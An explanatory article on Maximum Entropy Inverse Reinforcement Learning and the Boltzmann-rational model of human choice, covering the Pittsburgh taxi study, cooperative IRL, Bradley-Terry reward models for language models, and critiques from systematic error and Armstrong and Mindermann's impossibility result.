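# Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2008) and the Boltzmann-rational model of people

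## How the 2008 paper infers rewards from imperfect behaviour

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University introduced a method for inferring what people value from what they do, without assuming that they always do what is best for them. They tried it on the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The method assumes that people take better courses of action more often than worse ones, and that the odds of choosing the better one grow exponentially with the difference in value. Researchers now usually call this assumption Boltzmann rationality, after a formula of the same shape in statistical physics. They have since used it in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where a machine assists a person whose goals it has to learn, and in training language models on human preferences.

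### Rewards, routes and ambiguity

A Markov decision process (MDP) can describe a driver crossing a city. Its states are the road segments she can be on, and its actions are the turns open to her at the end of each segment. It also includes the probability of moving from one state to another after each action, and the rewards. A reward function gives each state or action a number for how much she values it. Most of these numbers are negative for a driver, so they can be called costs. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. This MDP is deterministic because the same turn from the same segment always leads to the same street.

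Reinforcement learning computes a good policy from a given reward function, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from the observed behaviour of a person, the demonstrator. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving to explain why this is useful. A driver trades off speed, following distance, pedestrians, lane changes and many other factors. Abbeel and Ng knew how to drive but did not believe they could write down how much weight each factor should get.

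To make the problem tractable, "Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" assumes that the reward is linear in known features. Each road segment has a list of features f, such as miles of motorway, miles of local road or whether it involves a left turn. The segment's reward is θ·f, where θ is an unknown list of weights. The total reward of a path is θ·f(path), where f(path) is the sum of the features along the path.

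Even so, behaviour does not determine the weights. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) studied demonstrators who behave optimally and found a large set of reward functions under which the observed policy is optimal. In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere, so every route is equally good and whatever the driver did was optimal. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) points out that the reward remains unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

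Ng and Russell's heuristic remedy was to prefer rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich took a related approach in 2006 with maximum margin planning. These methods have problems when the demonstrator makes mistakes, because there may be no reward function under which her behaviour is both optimal and clearly better than every alternative.

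Abbeel and Ng aimed to match the demonstrator's performance rather than recover her true reward. If a learner's policy produces the same average feature counts as the demonstrator's, then θ·f has the same average for both, whatever θ is. The learner therefore does exactly as well by the demonstrator's standards, without knowing them. But different policies can produce the same average feature counts. Suppose three routes to work take 10, 11 and 12 minutes, minutes are the only feature, and a commuter's trips average 10.42 minutes. She might take the 10-minute route 58% of the time and the 11-minute route otherwise, or the 10-minute route 79% of the time and the 12-minute route otherwise. Many other mixtures give the same average, and Abbeel and Ng offered no principle for choosing among them.

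### From feature counts to exponential odds

Ziebart and colleagues chose a probability distribution over paths using the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes set out in 1957. The principle selects the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that fit the known facts. Entropy here is −Σ P log P, summed over the possible paths. It is zero when one path has all the probability and largest when all paths are equally likely, so choosing the highest-entropy distribution adds the fewest assumptions to the known facts.

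For a deterministic MDP the problem is to maximise entropy subject to two constraints. The average feature counts under P must equal the observed average, and the probabilities must sum to one. Attach a multiplier to each constraint (θ for the features, μ for the sum) and set the derivative with respect to the probability of each path to zero:

−log P(path) − 1 + θ·f(path) + μ = 0

The logarithm of a path's probability is therefore its weighted feature count plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives

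P(path) = exp(θ·f(path)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ), the partition function, is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all paths. The multipliers θ entered as bookkeeping for a constraint. They end up exactly where reward weights would stand, which is the reason for reading them as rewards.

For the commuter, a weight of −1 per minute gives the routes rewards of −10, −11 and −12. Their probabilities are in the ratio 1 to 0.37 to 0.14, or about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. This mixture also averages 10.42 minutes, and its entropy is 0.83, compared with 0.68 and 0.51 for the two mixtures above.

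The derivation shows what an observer should assume if she knows only the average feature counts. It doesn't establish anything about how commuters behave. Using the same formula to describe a commuter requires a much stronger claim, that each extra unit of cost divides the odds of a route by e, about 2.7, however long the trip and whatever the source of the cost.

To fit θ, Ziebart and colleagues maximise the probability of the observed paths, which turns out to be the same problem in another form. The gradient, the direction in which to adjust the weights, is simply

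observed feature counts − feature counts expected under the model

The commuter's weight on minutes starts at zero, so the model gives each route a probability of one third, for an expected travel time of 11 minutes. The observed average is 10.42, so the gradient is −0.58 and the weight decreases. At −1 the expected and observed averages match and the fitting stops. For deterministic MDPs the problem is convex, so any optimum is global. Because the feature counts match at the end, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee of equal performance applies, provided the demonstrator's real reward is linear in the chosen features.

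The expected counts are the expensive part. Thirty junctions with two exits each already allow more than a billion paths. The 2008 algorithm avoids listing them by working through the network in two passes:

1. The backward pass starts at the possible end states, each with a value of 1. For every action in every state it multiplies the exponential of the state's reward by the value of the state that follows. Adding these products over the actions gives the value of the state itself, which is the total weight of all the ways of finishing the trip from there.
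2. Dividing an action's product by the value of its state gives the probability of that action.
3. The forward pass puts a probability of 1 on the starting point and pushes it through the network with those action probabilities, one step at a time. Summing over steps gives the expected number of visits to each state, and multiplying by the features of the states gives the expected feature counts.

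Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the published procedure only approximates the visit frequencies, and Ziebart confirmed this to them. Their exact version learned rewards better in their experiments. The flaw in the computation does not affect the path model.

### Three models that look alike

Later writers often conflate the path model with two other models that also contain an exponential. The three models make different predictions, sometimes very different ones.

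The older alternative models one action at a time. It gives each action in a state a probability proportional to exp(β Q*), where Q* is the total reward from taking that action and then making the best possible choices afterwards. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and in the limit of infinite β she always takes the best option. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) used this model to compute a probability distribution over possible reward functions, and *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active IRL* (2025) still defines its expert this way.

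In the field's general usage, a person is Boltzmann-rational, or noisily rational, if she chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its value, so her predicted choices depend a good deal on what counts as an option. The 2008 path model has no separate β, because the size of the weights also sets how consistently a person chooses. With three routes costing 10, 11 and 12, multiplying every weight by five raises the share of the lowest-cost route from 67% to over 99%, and dividing every weight by ten lowers it to 37%. A person who cares five times as much about each minute and a person who chooses five times as consistently behave identically in the model, so the data determine only the product of the weights and β.

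Ziebart and colleagues used a small road map to argue against the action-level model. Three equally good routes lead from A to B. At A the driver can take route 3 directly or take a road that later forks into routes 1 and 2. Both roads out of A have the same Q*, so the action-level model gives each 50%. Route 3 keeps its 50%, while routes 1 and 2 split the other half and get 25% each. On the way back from B to A, the forks come in a different order, so the percentages change even though the roads are the same. The path model gives each route a third in both directions, because its backward pass counts two ways to finish the trip by the forking road and one by the direct road.

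This distortion, which researchers on sequence models call label bias, can also make the worst route the most probable. If route 3 costs 10.5 and the other two cost 10 each, the action-level model gives route 3 about 38% and the others 31% each, while the path model gives the others 38% each and route 3 only 23%. In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* (2009), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues also criticised the action-level model because fitting it is not a convex problem and the result has no performance guarantee.

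The path model has its own defect when the world is random, because a path's probability then depends on luck as well as choice. The 2008 paper multiplies exp(θ·f(path)) by the probability of each random step along the path, assuming that randomness has little effect on behaviour. Suppose someone chooses between a sure 0 and an even gamble on +2 or −2. The sure option has weight exp(0) = 1, and the gamble has weight ½exp(2) + ½exp(−2), or about 3.76. Under this approximation, people choose the gamble 3.76/4.76, or 79%, of the time, even though both options have an average value of 0.

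The 79% consists of 78% for the winning path and about 1% for the losing path, but no policy can make a fair coin land on the winning side more than half the time. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, explained that their earlier approach in effect lets the person choose the outcome she wants by accepting a penalty, the logarithm of that outcome's probability. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a starker example, with a safe two-step path to a reward of 1 and a shortcut that leads half the time to a reward of −100. If the model discounts later rewards steeply enough, it favours the shortcut. The error is reversed when the model is used to infer rewards. Someone who takes the ±2 gamble half the time is indifferent to it, but a learner using the 2008 approximation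 would infer that she dislikes something about it enough to lower its reward by 1.3 units.

The 2010 repair changes which entropy to maximise. The entropy of whole paths includes the randomness of the world, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain outcomes. Causal entropy measures the randomness in the person's choices alone, adding up the entropy of each action given only what she knows when she takes it. Maximising causal entropy, again with matched feature counts, leads to a pair of equations that a computer solves backwards from the end of the task:

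Q(state, action) = reward + average of V over the possible next states

V(state) = log of the sum, over actions, of exp Q(state, action)

Each action then has probability exp(Q − V). If an ordinary maximum replaces the log-of-a-sum, the equations become value iteration, the standard method for finding an optimal policy. The causal-entropy model takes a plain average over chance outcomes, so both options in the gamble are worth 0 and each gets 50%. Gleave and Toyer show that this model and the path model coincide in a deterministic world, so the corrected model still gives equal thirds on the road map.

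| Model | What the exponential applies to | Three equally good routes | Share choosing the ±2 gamble over a sure 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path model (2008) | Total reward of a whole path, times the chance of its random steps | One third each | 79% |
| Action-level model (2007) | Value of an action if the best choices follow | 50%, 25%, 25% | 50% |
| Causal-entropy model (2010) | Value of an action if equally noisy choices follow, with a bonus for their entropy | One third each | 50% |

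Ziebart and colleagues tested the causal-entropy model on simulated players chasing and evading one another on a four-by-four grid, where an attempted move could fail. It predicted the players' actions consistently better than the earlier treatment of randomness did. The players were programs, so the experiment tests the mathematics of random worlds but provides little evidence about people. Snoswell and colleagues later found an exact derivation of the 2008 formula for random worlds, which its inventors had reached by a heuristic argument. They showed that, among the distributions that match the feature counts, the formula gives the one closest to the world's own dynamics. Even with this derivation, the formula still treats chance outcomes as if the agent could control them.

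### The Pittsburgh taxi study

Roads are close to deterministic, so the 2008 paper's experiment does not depend on the faulty approximation. The researchers collected GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours. They fitted the traces to a map of over 300,000 road segments and cut them into about 13,000 trips. After discarding roughly 30% of these as too short, too cyclic or too noisy, they trained on a fifth of the remainder and kept 7,403 trips for testing. They described each path with 22 features covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. All the drivers shared one set of weights. To make the fitting faster, the researchers considered only a class of reasonably good paths between the two ends of a trip.

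Each model then predicted the route of a test trip from its origin and destination. The comparison included the fastest route by expected travel time, maximum margin planning, and two versions of the action-level model. One version predicted the model's most probable path, and the other predicted the path with the highest total reward under the model's learned weights.

| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
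|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-level model | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-level model, cheapest path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Path model | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The path model came first on every measure, and Ziebart and colleagues report the improvements as statistically significant. The gain in route matching is small, however. The path model beats the fastest route by 6.4 percentage points, but the action-level model's weights already give 5.4 of those. Most of the benefit therefore comes from learning the drivers' preferences at all, and the choice between the two exponential models adds about one point. The gain in likelihood is larger. If the logarithms are natural, a difference of 1.06 means that the path model gave a typical route nearly three times the probability that the action-level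 model did. One would expect label bias to show here, since it distorts the spread of probability over routes more than the choice of a single best guess.

The study measures how well the model predicts routes, and nobody knew the drivers' real rewards to compare with the inferred ones. The researchers converted the weights into seconds, and the values look sensible. For example, a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds per road segment helped to rule out paths made of many short roads. But a model can predict routes well even if its weights misrepresent what drivers care about. A habit that many drivers share would appear in the weights as a preference.

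Because the path model gives every route a probability, it can also predict where a driver is going. Bayes' theorem combines how well the trip so far fits each possible destination with how common that destination is. If a cab is heading west, eastern destinations become unlikely, and the choice among the western ones depends on how common each is. *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a companion paper by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), extended the method to predicting the next turn. With time of day, accidents, construction and congestion among the features, the match between predicted and actual routes rose to 82.6% of the distance, according to figures Ziebart and colleagues gave in 2009. The fastest route matched 72.5%, and Markov models, which predict each turn from the goal's location without considering what the roads ahead are like, matched about 62%.

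## The case for treating people as noisily rational

People do not always take their best option, and assuming that they do can lead to absurd conclusions from a few lapses. Suppose the commuter whose three routes take 10, 11 and 12 minutes usually takes the shortest one but sometimes takes the 11-minute one. An observer who treats every choice as optimal has to conclude that the two routes are equally good. If minutes are the only feature, their weight must then be zero, meaning that she does not care about time at all. The Boltzmann-rational model avoids this conclusion because it allows for lapses. With a weight of −1 per minute, it gives the 11-minute route a probability of 24%, so her trips fit a person who wants to arrive sooner but does not always choose the fastest route.

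In their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the economists Rawat and Rust (2026) say this problem led researchers to move from margin methods to probabilistic ones. They add that an observer's features always miss something the demonstrator cared about.

Defenders also value the model because it assumes little. The 2008 derivation starts from average feature counts. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the same exponential from average performance. If a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by ε on average, the highest-entropy distribution over her options with that shortfall is Boltzmann-rational, and a larger ε gives a smaller β. The commuter averages 10.42 minutes when she could average 10, so her ε is 0.42 and her β is 1. If her ε were 1, she would average 11 minutes and her β would be 0, which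 means choosing at random. An observer who knows only how far a person falls short therefore has a good reason to use the exponential, but that reason no longer holds if the observer knows how she falls short, for example that she always overlooks one of the routes.

The exponential also takes less computation than other models of noisy choice, so researchers have been able to use it on very large problems. In the largest published application of IRL, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips. Their reward function had 360 million parameters, and the resulting policy improved route quality by 16 to 24% worldwide. They found that policies with randomness were more robust than planners that look only for the best route, but needed more computation, so they built a method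 that trades robustness against computation. The 16 to 24% improvement is for the whole system, and the exponential may account for only a small part of it. In the Pittsburgh taxi study, most of the improvement in route matching came from learning preferences at all.

### The same formula in economics

Social scientists reached the formula long before 2008. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that people choose each option with a probability proportional to its strength. The economist Daniel McFadden developed the exponential version, known in economics as the logit model, for one-off choices in 1973. John Rust extended it to sequences of choices in 1987.

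In the economists' version, the person makes no mistakes. Each option has a value Q, which the observer can model, plus a hidden part that only the person knows, and she always picks the option with the highest total. If the hidden parts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with spread σ, then to the observer, the probability that she picks an option is exp(Q/σ) divided by the sum of exp(Q/σ) over all her options. This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/σ. The commuter takes a longer route on a third of days, perhaps because she is dropping off a parcel or avoiding a street she dislikes.

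Rawat and Rust show that the causal-entropy model of 2010 gives the same choice probabilities as Rust's model. This helps explain the 2010 model's entropy bonus, which is otherwise hard to see as something a person would want. In Rust's model, the bonus equals the average value of the hidden parts of the options a person picks. A junction with several good exits is worth more than its best exit alone because each exit is another chance of a hidden advantage.

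The two readings fit the same choices equally well but differ in their practical consequences. If the commuter's longer trips are mistakes, a navigation app helps her by steering her back to the shortest route. If she had reasons for them, the app makes her worse off. But hidden reasons cannot explain everything. Rawat and Rust point out that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, beats every human at chess, so people are evidently not perfect optimisers. They also describe a third reading, which Filip Matejka and Alisdair McKay worked out in 2015, in which the randomness arises because finding out which option is best takes effort. Their result covers only one-off choices.

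The two fields agree partly because both needed a formula that people can work with, so their agreement is not fully independent confirmation. Rawat and Rust call the Gumbel assumption restrictive and stress how much computation it saves. If the hidden parts are normally distributed, for instance, the choice probabilities have no simple formula. Economists also assume that the hidden parts are independent from one moment to the next, again largely for computational reasons.

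### A game in which only the human knows the reward

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues brought the model into research on value alignment, the problem of making machines act on what people value. They saw two problems with using ordinary IRL for this. First, a robot that watched someone make coffee every morning and adopted her reward function would try to get coffee for itself. Second, ordinary IRL assumes that the person acts as if the robot were not there, which rules out teaching the robot, for example by explaining or demonstrating slowly.

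Cooperative IRL is a game between a human and a robot in which both receive the human's reward. The human knows the parameters θ of the reward function, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over them. Each player sees the state of the world and the other's actions, so the robot can learn about θ from what the human does. The definition does not include noise, and the optimal solutions in the 2016 paper assume a perfectly rational human. In the paper's experiments, the robot uses the 2008 method to infer the reward from the human's demonstration.

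A small example shows why the human would teach the robot. She makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. At θ = 0.49 she slightly prefers staples, so if she ignored the robot she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. If the robot expects her to ignore it, two staples tell it only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate is then about 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, and the total of 92 staples is worth 46.92. If she makes one of each, the robot takes θ to be 0.5 and makes 50 of each, and the total of 51 of each is worth 51. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn, but the total is worth 4.08 more. She should make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55, because 51 is then more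 than both 92θ and 92(1 − θ).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested teaching on a larger problem. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the game, and the robot acted alone for the second half, starting from a random point. The researchers ran the game with 500 random sets of reward weights, using 3 features and then 10. An expert demonstrator collected as much reward as she could. A teacher gave up some reward so that her path's feature counts would be closer to those the robot would expect from her θ, which helps because the 2008 method infers weights by matching feature counts. In one example, the expert went straight to the highest-reward spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else, while the teacher visited both high-reward areas. With both 3 and 10 features, teaching produced more accurate estimates and lower regret, meaning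 that the robot lost less reward by acting on its estimate instead of the true reward function.

The researchers also varied β, the degree of rationality the robot assumes. Here β can be distinguished from the scale of the reward because the weights have a fixed range, from −1 to 1. The teacher's regret was lowest at an intermediate β. When β is near zero, the robot treats her path as random and learns almost nothing from it. When β is very high, the robot expects her to take the best path. Many reward functions share the same best path, so she cannot signal which one is hers. A robot can therefore learn more by assuming some noise, even when the demonstrator is careful. The demonstrators were programs, so this is an argument about inference and not evidence that people are noisy in the way the model describes.

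### When the demonstrator teaches

Teaching is a problem for the 2008 method, which assumes that demonstrators act as if they were alone. Demonstrators who understand how the robot learns have an incentive to teach it instead, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned designers to expect this from experienced users.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to keep the exponential and change the values inside it. The human in their model can be Boltzmann-rational, but the value of each of her actions includes how the robot will respond, so an informative action is worth more to her. In one example, she and the robot prepare either a sandwich, which needs one meat and two bread, or a soup, which needs one meat, one bread and two tomatoes. Only she knows which one she wants. The robot starts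 with the meat. If she wants soup, she prepares tomatoes, and if she wants a sandwich, she does nothing for a turn. Waiting would waste a turn if she were alone, but here it lets the robot infer that she wants a sandwich, because she would have prepared tomatoes for soup.

In simulations, pairs who solved the game this way always made the right meal. When the human acted as if alone and the robot interpreted her actions accordingly, the pair failed up to half the time. Malik and colleagues also simulated noisy humans, using four possible recipes and averaging the results over robots with different expectations. When the human taught, pairs succeeded more than 90% of the time, even if she was Boltzmann-rational. Without teaching, they succeeded about 70% of the time with a rational human and about 40% with a noisy one. A very preliminary pilot study gave some signs that real people also teach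 robots this way.

A robot may not know whether a person is teaching it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which assumption is safer. A literal robot assumes that the person pursues her reward noisily, as if alone, while a pedagogic robot assumes that she is teaching. They proved that, in any game with a shared payoff, a literal robot paired with a teacher does at least as well as a pedagogic robot paired with a non-teacher. By their definition, a teacher does at least as well with a literal robot as a non-teacher does. A non-teacher, in turn, does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pedagogic one, because the literal robot is by definition her best partner.

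They then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or took away two points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants knew that another person would learn from their path and that they would earn a bonus based on the learner's score. The literal robot identified the reward function at least as often as the pedagogic robot, even from these teachers' paths. The difference was not statistically significant, but the pedagogic robot should have had a clear advantage, as it did with simulated teachers. This was partly because the non-teaching model described about 30% of the real teachers better. However, simulating that mixture lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy only to 90%, which was not enough to account for the result.

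The pedagogic model also predicted the teachers' paths better than the literal model did, yet it led to worse inferences about their rewards. Milli and Dragan showed how this can happen with a small example. Suppose a person has goal A or goal B. One action occurs only under A, another only under B, and a third under both. A model can predict behaviour much better by getting the frequency of the B-only action right, but this doesn't improve the inference, because that action already identifies the goal. The inference can go wrong only for the ambiguous action, where it depends on the probability the model gives that action under each goal. In the example, the model that gives the observed actions four times the probability is worse at recovering the goals.

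Milli and Dragan's results favour the simple Boltzmann model over a more elaborate one that also contains an exponential. Recent work on assistance games, another name for cooperative IRL, has compared the Boltzmann model with other kinds of model. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that helps people build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft without knowing the plan in advance. To choose a human model for training, they compared eight candidates with the actions of real players. They approximated Boltzmann rationality with a reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards entropy. Its prediction error on people building alone was 12.2, against 1.9 for the best model that imitated human players. It was also far too competent, finishing 96% of a house in five minutes when people finished 42%. The best imitation model finished only 17%.

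Laidlaw and colleagues chose a model that combines imitation with planning for reward. It had a prediction error of 2.0 and finished 44% of a house in five minutes. Real players needed significantly fewer actions with the resulting assistant than when they built alone, and they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human. The test used only one approximation to Boltzmann rationality, and a noisier one might have predicted people better. Still, the researchers needed a realistic model of a person for a complex task and did not choose the standard one, although they kept its idea that people pursue rewards.

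### One formula for many kinds of feedback

The model has also spread because it extends easily beyond demonstrations. Jeon and colleagues treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, whether or not the person sees it that way. The robot translates each option into a behaviour of its own and assumes that

P(option) = exp(β × reward of that behaviour) / sum of the same expression over all the options

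Jeon and colleagues call this reward-rational choice. Kinds of feedback then differ only in what the options are and how the robot translates them.

| Feedback | Options | Behaviour that the chosen option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | The path she showed |
| Comparison | The two paths in front of her | The path she preferred |
| Physical correction | Every push she could have given the robot | The robot's path, bent smoothly to follow the push |
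| Switching the robot off | Pressing the button or doing nothing | The path up to that moment, followed by standing still |

Switching a robot off is the least obvious case. The person chooses between pressing the button, which makes the robot stand still, and doing nothing, which lets it carry on along its path. If standing still is worth 0 and carrying on is worth −3, a person with β = 1 presses the button 95% of the time. After a press, the robot can lower its estimate of the reward for what it was about to do. Because all kinds of feedback depend on the same reward function, the robot can also combine different kinds by multiplying their probabilities. It has to know what the options were, though, and Jeon and colleagues warn that it may get them wrong when they are unstated.

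### From comparisons to language models

With only two options, A and B, the formula becomes

P(A over B) = exp(β r(A)) / (exp(β r(A)) + exp(β r(B)))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(β r(A)) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B)))) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B)))

In the Boltzmann-rational model, the probability that a person chooses one of two options depends only on the difference in their rewards. At β = 1, a person chooses each option 50% of the time if the rewards are equal, and chooses the better one 73% of the time if its reward is one point higher and 88% if it is two points higher.

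Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 as a method for analysing paired comparisons, so it does not derive from the 2008 paper. In its original form, each item has a positive strength p, and a judge prefers item i to item j with probability p_i/(p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as exp(r) gives the formula above, with β absorbed into the scale of r.

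In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used the formula to train a neural network as a reward function. People compared two segments of an agent's behaviour, and the network learned rewards whose totals over each segment predicted their choices. According to *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for such methods, this assumes a teacher who chooses at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model.

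Developers of language models use the same step. An annotator sees two responses to a prompt and picks one. A reward model, which is a network that scores responses, then learns to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the training procedure minimises

−log logistic(r(chosen response) − r(rejected response))

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and falls to 0.13 when the chosen response scores two points higher. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents Bradley-Terry as the standard basis for reward models and as an approximation that often works well.

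The formula was still standard in 2026. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adopted reward-rational choice for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops, and used it to work out which kind of feedback is most informative. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the reward function most, because each one counts against many alternatives at once. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed it down most, because they can rank any path against any other. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) also used Bradley-Terry for comparisons and the action-level Boltzmann model for demonstrations, but it modeled emergency stops differently. In its model, the person becomes more likely to intervene as the robot's poor actions add up, rather than weighing standing still against carrying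 on.

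## The case that the model misreads people

Random lapses cancel out over many choices, but much human error is systematic. People put off the same chores and overlook the same options year after year, and the Boltzmann-rational model can account for a repeated mistake only as part of the reward function. The critics' main objection is that a learner infers values that people do not hold when it treats systematic error as noise.

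### A short-sighted chooser

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between a near option, worth 1 to her, and a far option, worth 3. She is short-sighted, so when she chooses, the far option feels worth only 0.6. With β = 5, she picks the near option 1/(1 + exp(−5 × 0.4)), or 88%, of the time. A learner that knows β and the value of the near option, but ignores her short-sightedness, infers from the 88% that the far option is worth 0.6.

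More data does not correct the learner's estimate. After 100 choices it is 0.6, give or take about 0.06, and after 10,000 choices the margin shrinks to 0.006. Changing β does not help, because any positive β ranks the option she picks less often below the other one. A machine that used this estimate to choose for her would take the near option every time and get her 1, whereas one that copied her, mistakes included, would get her 1.24 on average because it would sometimes take the far option.

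Steinhardt and Evans made the general argument in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). In their main example, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working gives her a reward of −1, and finishing brings a positive reward that shrinks very slightly with each day of delay. A rational person would do the work on the first day or never, but Alice leaves it until the last day, as people often do with things they care about. Steinhardt and Evans fitted two models to her choices. The first assumed that she was rational apart from an unknown amount of noise. After six days, it gave a very high probability that she did not care about the task. When she finished on the last day, it attributed her behavior to heavy noise, and its estimate of the reward returned to roughly where it had started. The second model never gave a high probability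 that she did not care, because it allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which people weigh immediate effort so heavily that tomorrow always seems a better day to work.

The model also misreads people who act on false beliefs. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes she knew the opening hours will infer that she wanted a walk.

Checking the model's predictions may not expose such errors. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behavior correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but small mistakes about her plan would make it less accurate than the first model. Steinhardt and Evans find it reasonable to object that the details of how she works would reveal the goal, but they point out that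 language models that ignored grammatical structure long predicted text better than models built on it.

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano, who later led the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, considers an extreme case in which an observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer can predict her perfectly, but acting on those predictions only reproduces what she would have done. To do better than she does, the observer needs an error model, which identifies the parts of her behaviour that are mistakes. Christiano writes that this model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." He grants that a simple error model is good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that it will do for designing a city or running a company. The Pittsburgh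 and Google Maps results both come from the kind of narrow domain where he accepts a simple model.

To fit the model perfectly, a person would also have to know the exact value of every action before choosing at random among them, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out. The paper considers people who are still learning. The observer knows only that their average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero, and in general can infer their preferred action in each state but not how they rank the others. Assuming Boltzmann rationality lets the observer bound the error in the whole reward function, but much of that extra knowledge comes from the assumption.

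The annotators whose choices train language models can also err systematically. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the usual methods keep β fixed and so treat annotators' departures from the true reward as uniform random noise. For example, if annotators tend to prefer answers that agree with them, a reward model fitted this way will give answers higher scores for agreeing.

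### Any reward can explain any behaviour

The model cannot be corrected just by learning people's errors from their behaviour, along with their rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns her rewards into a policy. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) is the policy she follows. Every reward function fits every policy when paired with a planner that ignores the rewards and always produces that policy. The result holds even if the observer knows her complete policy and how her environment works, so watching her for longer cannot help.

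The short-sighted chooser illustrates the problem. Each of these accounts predicts that she picks the near option 88% of the time:

| Account of the person | Value of near option | Value of far option | Better for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, β = 5 | 1 | 3 | Far |
| Noisily rational, β = 5 | 1 | 0.6 | Near |
| Noisily anti-rational, β = −5 | −1 | −0.6 | Far |
| No preferences, follows a rule | 0 | 0 | Neither |

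An anti-rational person tends to choose what is worse for her, so she behaves like a rational person whose rewards all have the opposite sign. The ambiguities Ng and Russell described are milder. Doubling every reward, for instance, does not change which policy is best, and an observer can resolve some other ambiguities by watching a rational person in different environments. By contrast, Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy a machine follows, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the machine's regret at least half the largest possible.

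Scientists often deal with competing explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show in three steps why this does not help:

1. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy. A pair that fits therefore cannot be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few lines of code turn the policy into an absurd pair that fits. One such pair gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and makes her a perfect maximiser of that reward. Another gives her no preferences and has her follow the policy as a rule. These pairs are about as simple as any pair can be.
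3. Reversing the sign of the rewards and making the planner pursue the opposite takes hardly any extra code. The true pair and its exact opposite are therefore about equally simple.

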